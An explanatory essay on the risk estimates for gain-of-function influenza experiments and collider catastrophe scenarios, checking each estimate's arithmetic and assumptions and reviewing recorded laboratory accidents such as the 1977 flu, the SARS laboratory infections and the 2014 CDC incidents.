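In December 2014, two months after the US government paused funding for the riskiest flu and coronavirus experiments, two critics of the work published an estimate of the danger. Lipsitch, the Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a physician at a health security centre in Baltimore, thought that scientists had argued in words for long enough without settling anything. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimates how many deaths to expect from one laboratory spending a year on flu viruses that are both deadly and easily spread. They called the calculation illustrative and asked others to challenge it. By the following April, published estimates for this kind of experiment ranged from over a million expected deaths per laboratory per year to less than one accident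 in 33 billion years.

Each of these estimates is the product of several numbers. Looking at each number separately shows what kind of expert has to supply it, and which steps of the calculation a reader can check without an expert.

### From an infected worker to a pandemic

Lipsitch and Inglesby started with how often laboratory workers infect themselves. US laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins have to register with the government and report accidents. Between 2004 and 2010, they reported four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years of work at biosafety level 3, or a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory-year. Knowing virology is little help in judging this figure, which depends on how often people make mistakes (the subject of human reliability research) and whether laboratories report their accidents.

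The next number is the chance that one infected worker starts an outbreak that nobody can stop. Suppose each infected person infects two others on average. If that number varies only by chance, about 80% of outbreaks that begin with a single case will keep growing. But if most people infect nobody and a few infect dozens, most outbreaks end with the first case, and the figure can fall to about 10%. Epidemiologists build these models, but they need virologists to tell them how easily the virus passes between people. Lipsitch and Inglesby took a range of 5% to 60% from a computer simulation and some simpler models. Multiplying this range by 0.2% gives a chance of between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory-year of starting a pandemic.

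To estimate the death toll, Lipsitch and Inglesby started from past flu pandemics, which infected between 24% and 38% of the world's population. They applied those rates to the population at the time of their estimate, about 7 billion. They assumed that 60% of infected people would die in the worst case, close to the recorded figure for H5N1, and 1% if the virus were greatly weakened. The pandemic would then kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. Multiplying the lowest chance of a pandemic by the lowest death toll, and the highest chance by the highest toll, gives between 2,000 and 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

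| Factor | Figure used | Field that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 0.2% | Human reliability, statistics |
| Chance that one infection spreads widely | 5% to 60% | Epidemiology, with help from virology |
| Share of the world infected | 24% to 38% | Epidemiology |
| World population | 7 billion | Demography |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% to 60% | Virology, clinical medicine |

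An influenza virologist therefore has special authority on the last number in the table and part of the second. The multiplication requires no expertise. The article at first gave the lowest death toll as 2 million, an error its authors later corrected. Any reader could have found it with a calculator, because 24% of 7 billion is about 1.7 billion, and 1% of that is about 17 million.

The top figure requires a virus that spreads like pandemic flu and kills as large a share of the people it infects as H5N1 killed among confirmed patients. No known flu virus has done both. Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that they might also have overstated the risk because most laboratories doing this work have better containment than ordinary level 3, their workers may be vaccinated, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. They said they might have understated it because some countries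 have laxer standards than the United States, and because they had divided infections at level 3 by the laboratory-years of all registered laboratories, including those at other levels. Nobody had published separate figures.

The estimate also depends on which laboratory records are used. Laboratories at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the NIH, counted three infections in 634,500 hours of work at level 3, or about one infection per 100 full-time workers per year. At this rate, the expected deaths are roughly 10,000 to 10 million per full-time worker per year.

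### Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory

Fouchier, who had led the Rotterdam experiment, objected that Lipsitch and Inglesby had based their calculation on an average of other people's laboratories. In January 2015 he repeated the calculation for his own laboratory in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*.

None of the infections in the US reports involved a virus, so he inferred that the chance of catching one was below one in 70,000 per worker per year. His staff handled the flu viruses inside airtight boxes, through gloves fixed to the front, and worked in pairs when they handled animals. He assumed that these and other precautions made an infection at least ten times less likely. Everyone had been vaccinated against H5N1, and anyone who might have been exposed would get an antiviral drug. He assumed that the vaccine would prevent 65% of infections and the drug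 80% of the rest. That reduced the risk to less than one in 10 million per worker per year, so with ten workers, the laboratory should expect an infection less than once in a million years.

Fouchier then lowered his estimate of the chance of spread, starting from the range of 5% to 60%. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus. He divided by 100 again because the hospital would quarantine the worker, who would meet at most one other person instead of about 100. Finally, he halved the result because the virus had adapted to ferrets and not to people. By this estimate, at most about one infection in 33,000 would pass to anyone else. Combining this with his estimate of how often a worker would be infected, he expected an infection that spread less than once every 33 billion years, and noted that the Earth is about 5 billion years old.

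He also thought the death tolls were unrealistic. Virologists have long made vaccines by growing a virus in another host until it becomes weak in humans, so adapting a virus to ferrets might make it less dangerous to people. Mild cases of H5N1 go uncounted, so the real share of infected people who die might be far below 60%. Because flu pandemics have arisen naturally about every 30 years, he thought the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory.

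A national average leaves out much of this, and few people outside the Rotterdam laboratory knew it. If the airtight boxes work as Fouchier described, it would be wrong to assign his laboratory the same risk as one where staff work at open-fronted cabinets. But Fouchier acknowledged that he had no measurement of how much the precautions helped, and he hoped the assessment the US government had ordered would supply one.

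### Checking Fouchier's reductions

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, which the journal published the same day, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) objected to almost every reduction. Several of their objections require statistics or logic more than virology.

Fouchier treated no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years as proof that the rate was below one in 2,044. But if the rate were exactly one in 2,044, there would still be about a 37% chance of seeing no infections in that many laboratory-years. By the statistical "rule of three", *n* trials without an event give 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because, if the rate is *p*, the chance of no events in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Here the limit is 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15% per laboratory-year, not much lower than the 0.2% that Fouchier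 was trying to improve on.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also accused him of counting vaccines and drugs twice. Many of the workers in the US records had already been vaccinated or had taken drugs promptly after an accident, so the recorded infections had often happened despite these precautions. They called both the factor of 10 for better containment and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. From clinical studies, they estimated that drugs and a vaccine would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

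Fouchier's multiplication also assumes that his safeguards fail independently, but many of them depend on someone noticing the accident. A worker who does not know about an exposure takes no drug and enters no quarantine. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, drugs and quarantine together can reduce the risk at most tenfold, whereas Fouchier's figures for the two, factors of 5 and 100, multiply to 500. His precautions also would not protect anyone if a colleague sent live virus to another building by mistake, and Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that US government laboratories had recently made similar errors.

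The argument about ferrets is harder for an outsider to judge. Lipsitch and Inglesby recalled that Fouchier had described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He had justified the experiment by saying that spread between ferrets helps predict spread between people, and they thought that if he now dismissed the risk because the species differ, he would also have to give up much of the benefit. They imagined that a quarter of the viruses made this way were dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, which is still high, but health officials who used the results to pick out threatening viruses in nature would pick a harmless one three times out of four.

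Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, later tested the connection between flu transmission in ferrets and in people, using 240 estimates. Spread among ferrets accounted for about 66% of the variation in spread among people. They warned that ferret experiments use too few animals to classify a new virus with certainty. Fouchier's halving for ferret adaptation could therefore be right, but these results do not support treating a virus that spreads between ferrets as harmless to people.

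Small samples also weaken the evidence on deaths. Fouchier had reported that no ferrets died after catching the virus through the air. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that only six ferrets had caught it that way, so the true death rate could be anywhere from zero to 46%.

### Klotz's 14 deaths a year

Lynn Klotz, a scientist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, thought Fouchier's infection rate far too low but decided to see what would happen if it were right. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, accepted one chance in a million per laboratory per year. He supposed that 30 laboratories did this kind of work for ten years, which makes 300 laboratory-years and a 0.0003 chance of at least one infection that reaches the community. He put the chance that such an infection would cause a pandemic at 10%. If the pandemic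 infected 20% of 7 billion people and killed 10% of them, 140 million would die:

0.0003 × 0.1 × 140 million = 4,200 expected deaths

Dividing that total among 30 laboratories and ten years gives 14 expected deaths per laboratory per year. Klotz remarked that no ethics board would approve a study of human subjects with 14 potential deaths a year. The comparison is fair only if one measures risk by expected deaths alone, because Klotz's figure represents a one-in-10-million chance each year of killing 140 million people.

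He also questioned what "once in a million years" means. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the chance of at least one infection within a million years is about 63%, and an infection is as likely in the first year as in the last. Long waiting times sound safe even when the event could kill millions.

Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, disputed three of Klotz's numbers. He said that little more than a handful of laboratories had done this work, not 30. He thought Klotz had no good reason to replace Fouchier's figure for onward spread with 10%. He called 140 million deaths an apocalyptic scenario at odds with past flu pandemics. But he conceded that his factor of 10 for better containment was an assumption that needed more analysis. He also conceded that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that no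 biosafety measure can stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the laboratory.

His objection about the number of laboratories applies to the total but not to the 14 deaths. Klotz multiplied by 30 laboratories and then divided by 30, so he would have reached the same 14 with six.

The number of expected deaths depends heavily on the chance of spread. Klotz uses 10%, which is more than 3,000 times Fouchier's highest figure. Using Fouchier's figure instead reduces Klotz's estimate from 14 deaths a year to about 0.004, or one death every 240 years. The assumed death toll matters almost as much. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite estimates that the 2009 flu pandemic killed at least 100,000 to 200,000 people. If an escaped virus killed that many, Klotz's estimate would fall from 14 deaths a year to between 0.01 and 0.02.

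| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Klotz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of infection per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | Below 0.003% | 10% |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 20 million to 1.6 billion | Far fewer, but no figure | 140 million |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 to 1.6 million | No figure | 14 |

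Klotz answered in a letter to the biosecurity board, reprinted in the Foundation for Vaccine Research's *Where Should the Red Lines Be Drawn?* (2015). He defended the 10% by citing published models of how outbreaks grow, and argued that once an unnoticed infection leaves the building, its spread is out of Fouchier's control. This is a good reason to reject Fouchier's quarantine factor in those cases, but it does not establish how well the virus would spread between people, which nobody could test ethically.

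### The assessment the US government commissioned

The US government wanted a risk estimate from people with no stake in the research. In March 2015 the NIH gave a $1.1 million contract to Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The firm had eight months and produced a report of about a thousand pages. Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, presented the results to the biosecurity board in January 2016.

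His slides, in NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016), divide the risk much as Lipsitch and Inglesby had. One model estimated the chance that an infection would occur outside containment, a second the chance that an outbreak would escape local control, and a third the harm from a global pandemic. For the first model, the analysts traced the combinations of mistakes and breakdowns that could lead to an infection. Although the study was designed to be independent, part of its evidence came from interviews with researchers about how often they did each procedure and how much virus they used, because only people who do the work know such details.

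The analysts could not estimate how often laboratory workers make mistakes, though, because almost nobody had measured it. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, described "large and stunning gaps" in knowledge about laboratory accidents. They had concluded that human error was the main source of risk. In their model, for example, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet they found only one study that had measured human error in biological workplaces, which was about animal bites, and had to borrow error rates from nuclear power and aerospace. The United States had no complete record of laboratory accidents and near misses, and apparently no complete count of its high-containment laboratories.

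Ritterson and Casagrande contrasted this with aviation. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people. Another airline's plane had nearly crashed for the same reason a few weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The government then set up a system for reporting even minor mistakes without blame, and accident rates later fell to about a third of their early-1970s level. Ritterson and Casagrande thought that $5 million a year, about a thousandth of the budget of the NIH's infectious disease institute, would do much to fill the gaps in biology.

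Gryphon lacked the data to estimate the risks of altered and natural viruses separately, so it compared the two. If a worker is equally likely to spill a tube whatever is in it, the unknown rate of spills cancels out of the comparison. Some results were clear. Making a bird flu virus more transmissible between people could raise the risk greatly, while several other kinds of experiment raised it little or not at all.

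But comparing risks is not enough to decide whether to allow an experiment. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, asked whether a hundredfold increase from a low level of risk was enough to refuse funding, and whether it mattered if a team down the hall was working on a more dangerous natural virus. There was no agreement on how much risk from natural viruses was acceptable, and he thought much of the dispute came from different opinions about this. He also warned that laboratory researchers may not know enough epidemiology to describe the risk of their own strains, which counts against leaving the assessment to the scientists doing the experiment.

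The result also depends on what the experiment is compared with. In comments to the biosecurity board in 2015, Lipsitch imagined an antibiotic that cures a deadly infection but causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. Doctors would prescribe it if the alternative were no treatment, but not if another antibiotic worked equally well without harming the liver. Lipsitch wanted the board to compare the disputed experiments with safer flu research that the same money could fund, not with doing nothing.

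A draft of the Gryphon report included one rough absolute estimate. The analysts knew of no infections in about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years. They assumed that three had gone unreported and calculated that work on ordinary seasonal flu could cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) adapted the draft's numbers to altered bird flu and got about 16 expected deaths per laboratory per year.

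This is close to the 14 he had calculated from Fouchier's infection rate, but only by coincidence, because his new infection rate was 45 times higher, his chance of a pandemic was 25 times lower, and he had lowered the death toll to 90 million. Klotz later used newer accident reports in *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise* and got 8,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year if the virus was about as deadly as the 1918 flu, or 109 if it was more like seasonal flu. All the multiplication was correct, but the answers varied because nobody knows the inputs well.

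The public still has little to check such figures against. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in *High Risk Research* (2026) that the health department publish more about how it assesses and reduces the risk of these experiments.

### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Physicists had a similar argument some years earlier, about a danger with no accident records. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine built to smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Newspapers reported fears that it might destroy the planet. One fear was that it would create a small black hole that swallowed the Earth. Another was that it would create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of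 itself. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, gave theoretical reasons why these disasters should not happen. They also pointed out that the Moon has survived billions of years of being hit by cosmic rays, fast particles from space, and that some of these collisions resemble those at RHIC. Around the same time, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, argued that dangerous strangelets made by collisions in space would fall into stars and make them explode. Because astronomers see few such explosions, the three physicists calculated that the chance of a catastrophe over RHIC's lifetime was below one in 50 million.

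Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, objected to calling this limit reassuring. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), he multiplied it by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and calculated that it allowed up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit that Jaffe and colleagues had derived from cosmic rays allowed up to 60,000. Kent compared these figures with the rules that protect the public from radiation. He argued that to be consistent with those rules, the chance of destroying the world could be no more than about one in 10¹⁵ (a million billion) per year, even without counting people not yet born.

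Kent's figures are upper limits, not estimates. The 120 deaths mean only that the evidence from exploding stars alone could not rule out a risk of that size. Kent acknowledged that Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theoretical arguments, which they thought excluded a catastrophe altogether. He was criticizing physicists who had said the limits alone were good enough. Kent is a physicist, but this criticism required only one multiplication and some knowledge of safety policy.

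Arguing from the planet's survival has another problem. Even if cosmic rays often destroyed planets, people would still find themselves on one that had survived, because nobody could live on the others. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out in *Nature* in 2005, and avoided the problem by considering how late the Earth formed compared with other planets. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early. From this they calculated that natural events destroy a planet like ours at most about once in a billion years.

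The debate resumed before CERN started the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), estimated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. Critics had noticed a gap in this argument. Anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving at enormous speed and might pass straight through the Earth, while a black hole made by two beams colliding head-on could be slow enough to stay. Physicists expected such black holes to evaporate at once, but nobody had observed this.

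Giddings and Mangano, two physicists, therefore assumed in another 2008 paper that the black holes would not evaporate. They looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If cosmic rays created black holes that could destroy the Earth quickly, these stars would have been destroyed long ago, but astronomers can still see old ones. The critics' objection led to a better argument, although it took specialists to construct it. Four of the five people who wrote the LHC review worked at CERN, so readers had reason to want outside checks.

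### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg raised a problem that applies to any tiny risk estimate. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, the figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The total probability is then:

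P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The expert reports P(X|A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, but the total risk also includes the chance that the argument is wrong and disaster follows. Suppose an expert gives the risk as one in a billion, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and the risk would be one in 10,000 if it did. The sound-argument part of the sum is about one in a billion, and the flawed-argument part is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million. The total is therefore about one in 10 million, a hundred times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. To lower it, the expert would have to make the argument less likely to be wrong, since making the original calculation more precise would not help.

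Experts do make such mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg describe the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The designers understood the physics but had left an important reaction out of their model. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

The formula casts more doubt on Fouchier's estimate than on Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Fouchier's figure amounts to a yearly chance of about one in 33 billion that an infection in his laboratory spreads. If there is a 1% chance that he made a serious mistake, and the risk in that case is one in 10,000, the lowest that Lipsitch and Inglesby gave for starting a pandemic, then the total risk is about one in a million, some 33,000 times his figure. The possibility of error lowers a high estimate much less than it raises a low one. Even a 50%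 chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby are completely wrong and the risk is zero would only halve their estimate.

Someone with basic scientific understanding can use the formula to see that a stated risk of one in 33 billion is too small to believe as the total risk. She can also ask whether anyone independent has checked the argument, and whether it relies on a single line of reasoning. But the formula doesn't give her P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails, and estimating that for a collider requires knowledge of physics. The one in 10,000 used in the collider-style example is invented. If the true figure were one in a billion, a flaw in the argument would hardly change the total risk.

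Physicists have a good reply, which is that a mistake in a safety argument would not in itself make the collider dangerous. A black hole from the LHC could destroy the Earth only if space had extra dimensions of a particular kind, the collider made black holes, and they lasted instead of evaporating and then grew fast enough to matter. Physicists regard each of these as speculative or unlikely, so they would put the chance of disaster far below one in 10,000 even if the safety argument were wrong. The theoretical physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed joked to The New York Times in 2008 that there was also a minuscule chance of the collider making dragons that might eat us. Quantum physics seldom gives a probability of exactly zero, so if any nonzero risk were enough reason to stop, nobody could do anything.

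Physicists also have more than one argument for safety. If three arguments each had a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. But a mistake about gravity could undermine both the claim about evaporation and the one about white dwarfs. The white dwarf argument still strengthens the case, because it holds even if black holes do not evaporate.

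In 2000, the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero suggested a way to look for shared mistakes. One team of experts would assess an experiment as objectively as it could, while a second team tried its hardest to prove the experiment dangerous. Both teams would need specialist knowledge, but other people could follow the exchange and see which objections the first team had failed to answer.

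## Records of laboratory accidents

Fouchier and his critics disagreed about how often laboratory workers infect themselves and what happens next. Racaniello told PBS NewsHour in 2012 that laboratories had handled dangerous microbes for years without a disaster. Several research teams have since searched for reports of past accidents, and the US government publishes yearly totals, so anyone can compare such statements with the recorded accidents. Counting accidents requires no knowledge of virology, but it is easy to overlook what each count includes.

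### What the reviews counted

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 infections among laboratory staff and students, eight of whom died. The cases come from a search of medical journals and three online collections of infection reports, in English, Chinese and German. The count excludes workers who were exposed to a pathogen but not infected.

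Few of these infections involved pathogens like those in the flu dispute. Half were *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, and 109 of those came from one outbreak among American microbiology students and clinical laboratory staff. Only one of the infections was influenza. About 69% of the infections followed what the reviewers called procedural errors, such as mishandling a specimen or choosing the wrong protective equipment.

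Blacksell and colleagues counted escapes separately and found 16, of which 12 reached the world outside the laboratory. They list human infections for only five. One of these five happened in 2019 at a factory in Lanzhou, China, that made animal vaccines. The factory used expired disinfectant, and its waste gas carried live *Brucella* bacteria over the neighbourhood. These bacteria cause brucellosis, a feverish illness that seldom kills. Health officials found 10,528 infections, 34 times as many as all the laboratory infections in the review. An average over many accidents is a poor measure of harm when one accident can cause more harm than all the others combined.

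*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events, all involving pathogens that someone could use as a weapon or that need similar safeguards. The events include deliberate attacks, accidents in weapons programmes, and incidents that infected nobody, such as missing specimens. Manheim and Lewis collected them from news stories, government reports and documents released under freedom of information laws, in a search they call non-systematic. Their table contains errors, such as classing smallpox as a bacterium, so it is more useful as a list of cases than as data for statistics.

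The deadliest accident in their table is the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. Excluding weapons programmes, attacks and the 1977 flu, the table lists four deaths. A medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox in 1978 after working a floor above a smallpox laboratory. A Russian researcher died of Ebola in 2004 after pricking herself with a contaminated needle. The same year, a Beijing student caught SARS at a research institute, and her mother died of it. Malcolm Casadaban, a scientist in Chicago, died of plague in 2009.

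Estimates from such lists of how often an escape spreads depend on how the reviewers chose their cases. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, list 70 leaks since 1901, of which 56 (80%) infected people in the community, compared with five in 16 for Blacksell and colleagues. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues had set out to collect leaks that caused outbreaks, so a high share is expected. Totals also depend on the search. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025) covered 2000 to 2024, only three more years than Blacksell and colleagues, and found 712 infections instead of 309.

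### The US government's yearly figures

American laboratories must report accidents with "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins listed as especially dangerous. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, and the Department of Agriculture run the reporting system together. As of mid-2026, the newest report in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* was for 2024.

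That year the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. A release is any event that exposes a worker or takes a pathogen outside its first barrier, including a needlestick or a spill outside a safety cabinet. Laboratories that had not registered to work with select agents sent in 190 of the release reports. Many laboratories of this kind test patients' samples and learn only afterwards what was in them. The unregistered laboratories also accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment. None of the 945 fell ill. Most of the releases had nothing to do with research like Fouchier's.

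The program's figures for other years are similar. It received 158 release reports in 2020, one of which led to an illness, according to USDA (2022). Between 2004 and 2010 it received 639 reports, and 11 people were infected, or about one for every 58 reports. None of the 11 died or infected anyone else, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*.

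The program also states that since it began in 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory worker and made no member of the public ill. This is good evidence, but only about those laboratories and the listed agents. Casadaban's death from plague in 2009 does not contradict this record, because he was working with a weakened strain that the rules exempted.

### The flu that came back in 1977

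In 1977 a type of flu that had disappeared from people 20 years earlier returned and spread around the world. Chinese laboratories isolated it in May, but the Soviet Union was the first to report it, so it became known as the Russian flu. Flu viruses normally change from year to year, but this one was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Nearly everyone who has studied it thinks it was kept in a freezer in the intervening years. It was mild, and it mostly affected people aged 26 or younger, who had never been exposed to it. At the US Air Force Academy, 76% of the cadets fell ill within nine days.

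The World Health Organization (WHO) ruled out a laboratory accident at the time. It relied on the answers of flu researchers in China and the Soviet Union, who had the strongest reason to deny one. They said their laboratories had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for a long time.

In *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), Rozo and Gronvall compared three explanations for the virus's return. They could not exclude a biological weapon but thought it unlikely, since experts do not believe the Soviet weapons programme seriously pursued flu. A laboratory accident would explain the virus's old genes, but they pointed out that the virus appeared in three parts of northern China at almost the same time, which is odd if it came from one laboratory. That objection is weaker if the virus had been spreading unnoticed. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen'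 Virus Genome Sequences* cites genetic evidence that the release happened about a year before anyone detected the virus.

Rozo and Gronvall favoured the third explanation, a vaccine trial that went wrong. Soviet scientists tested live flu vaccines, which contain weakened virus, on almost 40,000 children between 1962 and 1973. In 1977, a plant in Odessa was mass-producing a live vaccine against this type of flu. Many samples from the outbreak grew poorly at higher temperatures, as weakened vaccine viruses typically do. C. M. Chu, a leading Chinese virologist, also told the flu scientist Peter Palese that the virus came from trials in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus. This is hearsay, but Chu was well placed to know.

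An outbreak of swine flu at a US Army base in early 1976 had raised fears of a pandemic, which gave researchers a reason to test vaccines at the time. *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* (Burke and Schleunes, 2024) begins its account of the Russian flu with that outbreak and the American vaccination programme that followed. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that participants at a WHO meeting in April 1976 urged extreme caution about live vaccines made from the new swine strain, after hearing that several groups outside western Europe planned to make them.

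Both sides of the gain-of-function dispute have used the 1977 H1N1 influenza case. Critics of the research cite it as a laboratory accident that caused a global epidemic. Rozo and Gronvall replied that a failed vaccine trial is not a laboratory accident, and that laboratories in 1977 lacked modern precautions anyway. *1977 H1N1 influenza virus is not relevant to the gain of function*, on Racaniello's blog virology.ws, supported their position, while Furmanski's *The 1977 H1N1 influenza virus reemergence demonstrated gain-of-function hazards* (2015) supported the critics. Rozo and Gronvall thanked Kawaoka for comments on their article, which is a reason to check their argument but not to dismiss it.

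Nobody can use the 1977 flu pandemic to estimate how often modern laboratories leak. But on either of the two likelier explanations, the virus came from a scientific freezer and spread around the world, and the specialists responsible did not foresee it. A similar outbreak nearly followed in 2004 and 2005, when a company that made test kits mistakenly sent thousands of laboratories the flu virus behind the 1957 pandemic. Hardly anyone born since 1968 had immunity to that virus, but nobody was infected.

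### SARS in three cities

The SARS epidemic killed nearly 800 people before health officials stopped it in July 2003. Over the following nine months, six people caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing.

| | Singapore | Taipei | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2003 | December 2003 | February to April 2004 |
| People who caught SARS at a laboratory | 1 | 1 | 4 |
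| Other people who then caught it | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Deaths | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contacts traced or quarantined | 84 | 74 | 747 |

The Singapore patient was a graduate student who thought he was working with West Nile virus, but his samples were contaminated with the SARS virus. Investigators also found that the laboratory had poor records and faulty equipment, and that the student had received too little training for work at biosafety level 3.

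The Taipei laboratory operated at biosafety level 4, the highest. A military scientist there found a leaking bag of waste and cleaned it up hastily, without the right protective equipment, because he had a trip to make. He then flew to a conference in Singapore. WHO investigators learned that staff worked shifts of 12 to 14 hours and had no procedure for reporting accidents.

A student at the national virology institute in Beijing fell ill with SARS in March 2004, although she did not work with the virus, and nobody knows how she caught it. She travelled home by train while ill. Her mother, who nursed her, caught the disease and died. A hospital nurse also caught it and passed it to five more people. A researcher at the same institute fell ill separately in April. Investigators later learned that two other students there had caught SARS in February, apparently because one of them had failed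 to kill the virus in a sample before taking it to a shared microscope room. Both had gone to hospital that month, but the first joint report by WHO and China left them out, according to Dhawan and colleagues.

These cases count against Fouchier's assumption that quarantine would keep a sick worker from meeting more than one other person. The Singapore student had 84 contacts, and neither he nor the Beijing student had any reason to think they had been near SARS. Fouchier could fairly answer that his own staff knew which virus they were handling and had better equipment.

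The outbreaks also offer some reassurance. Five of the six people did not infect anyone else, and quarantine stopped the one chain of infection. But SARS patients spread the virus mainly once they are seriously ill, whereas people with flu can pass it on before they feel sick, so an escaped flu virus would be harder to contain.

### The accidents of 2014

The three accidents that reopened the American debate in 2014 were much less serious. Early in the year, a CDC laboratory sent poultry researchers at the Department of Agriculture a sample of mild bird flu contaminated with H5N1. In June, staff at a CDC bioterrorism laboratory passed live anthrax bacteria, which they thought they had killed, to colleagues working with less protection. In July, someone clearing out an NIH laboratory found the old vials of smallpox virus in cold storage. Blacksell and colleagues list no infections from any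 of the three.

The incidents at CDC and the NIH alarmed people because CDC, with the Department of Agriculture, regulates all other American laboratories that handle select agents, and the NIH funds much of the research. If staff at these agencies could lose track of smallpox, it was hard to argue that only careless or poorly funded laboratories make such mistakes.

The same anthrax error had happened before. In 2004, researchers in Oakland, California, injected 50 mice with anthrax that was supposed to be dead, and realized it was alive when 49 of the mice quickly died. A British government laboratory sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2012, and in 2015 a US Army site in Utah was found to have shipped it too.

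Many of these accidents happened because somebody believed a dangerous sample was harmless. This was true of the student in Singapore, the laboratories that received the flu test kits, and three workers at Boston University who caught tularaemia, a serious bacterial disease, in 2004 from what they took to be a safe strain. Gloves, airtight cabinets and vaccines do little to prevent such accidents, because people who think a sample is harmless may not use them.

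### Accidents that nobody records

Nearly everyone involved in a laboratory accident has a reason to keep quiet. Manheim and Lewis point out that workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing money, and governments fear embarrassment. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth only 13 years later. Boston University reported its tularaemia cases late, and the press covered them mainly because of the delay.

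The best measure of how many laboratory infections go unreported comes from Belgium, where researchers surveyed laboratory workers anonymously about the years 2007 to 2012. Only three infections had become public. The survey found 74 to 95 more, so the public had heard of fewer than one in 25. Between 19 and 26 of the unreported infections involved more dangerous pathogens, such as those that cause tuberculosis and rabies. The ratio may not hold elsewhere, because the survey covered one country and included hospital laboratories as well as research ones. Still, the worldwide totals are probably far from complete.

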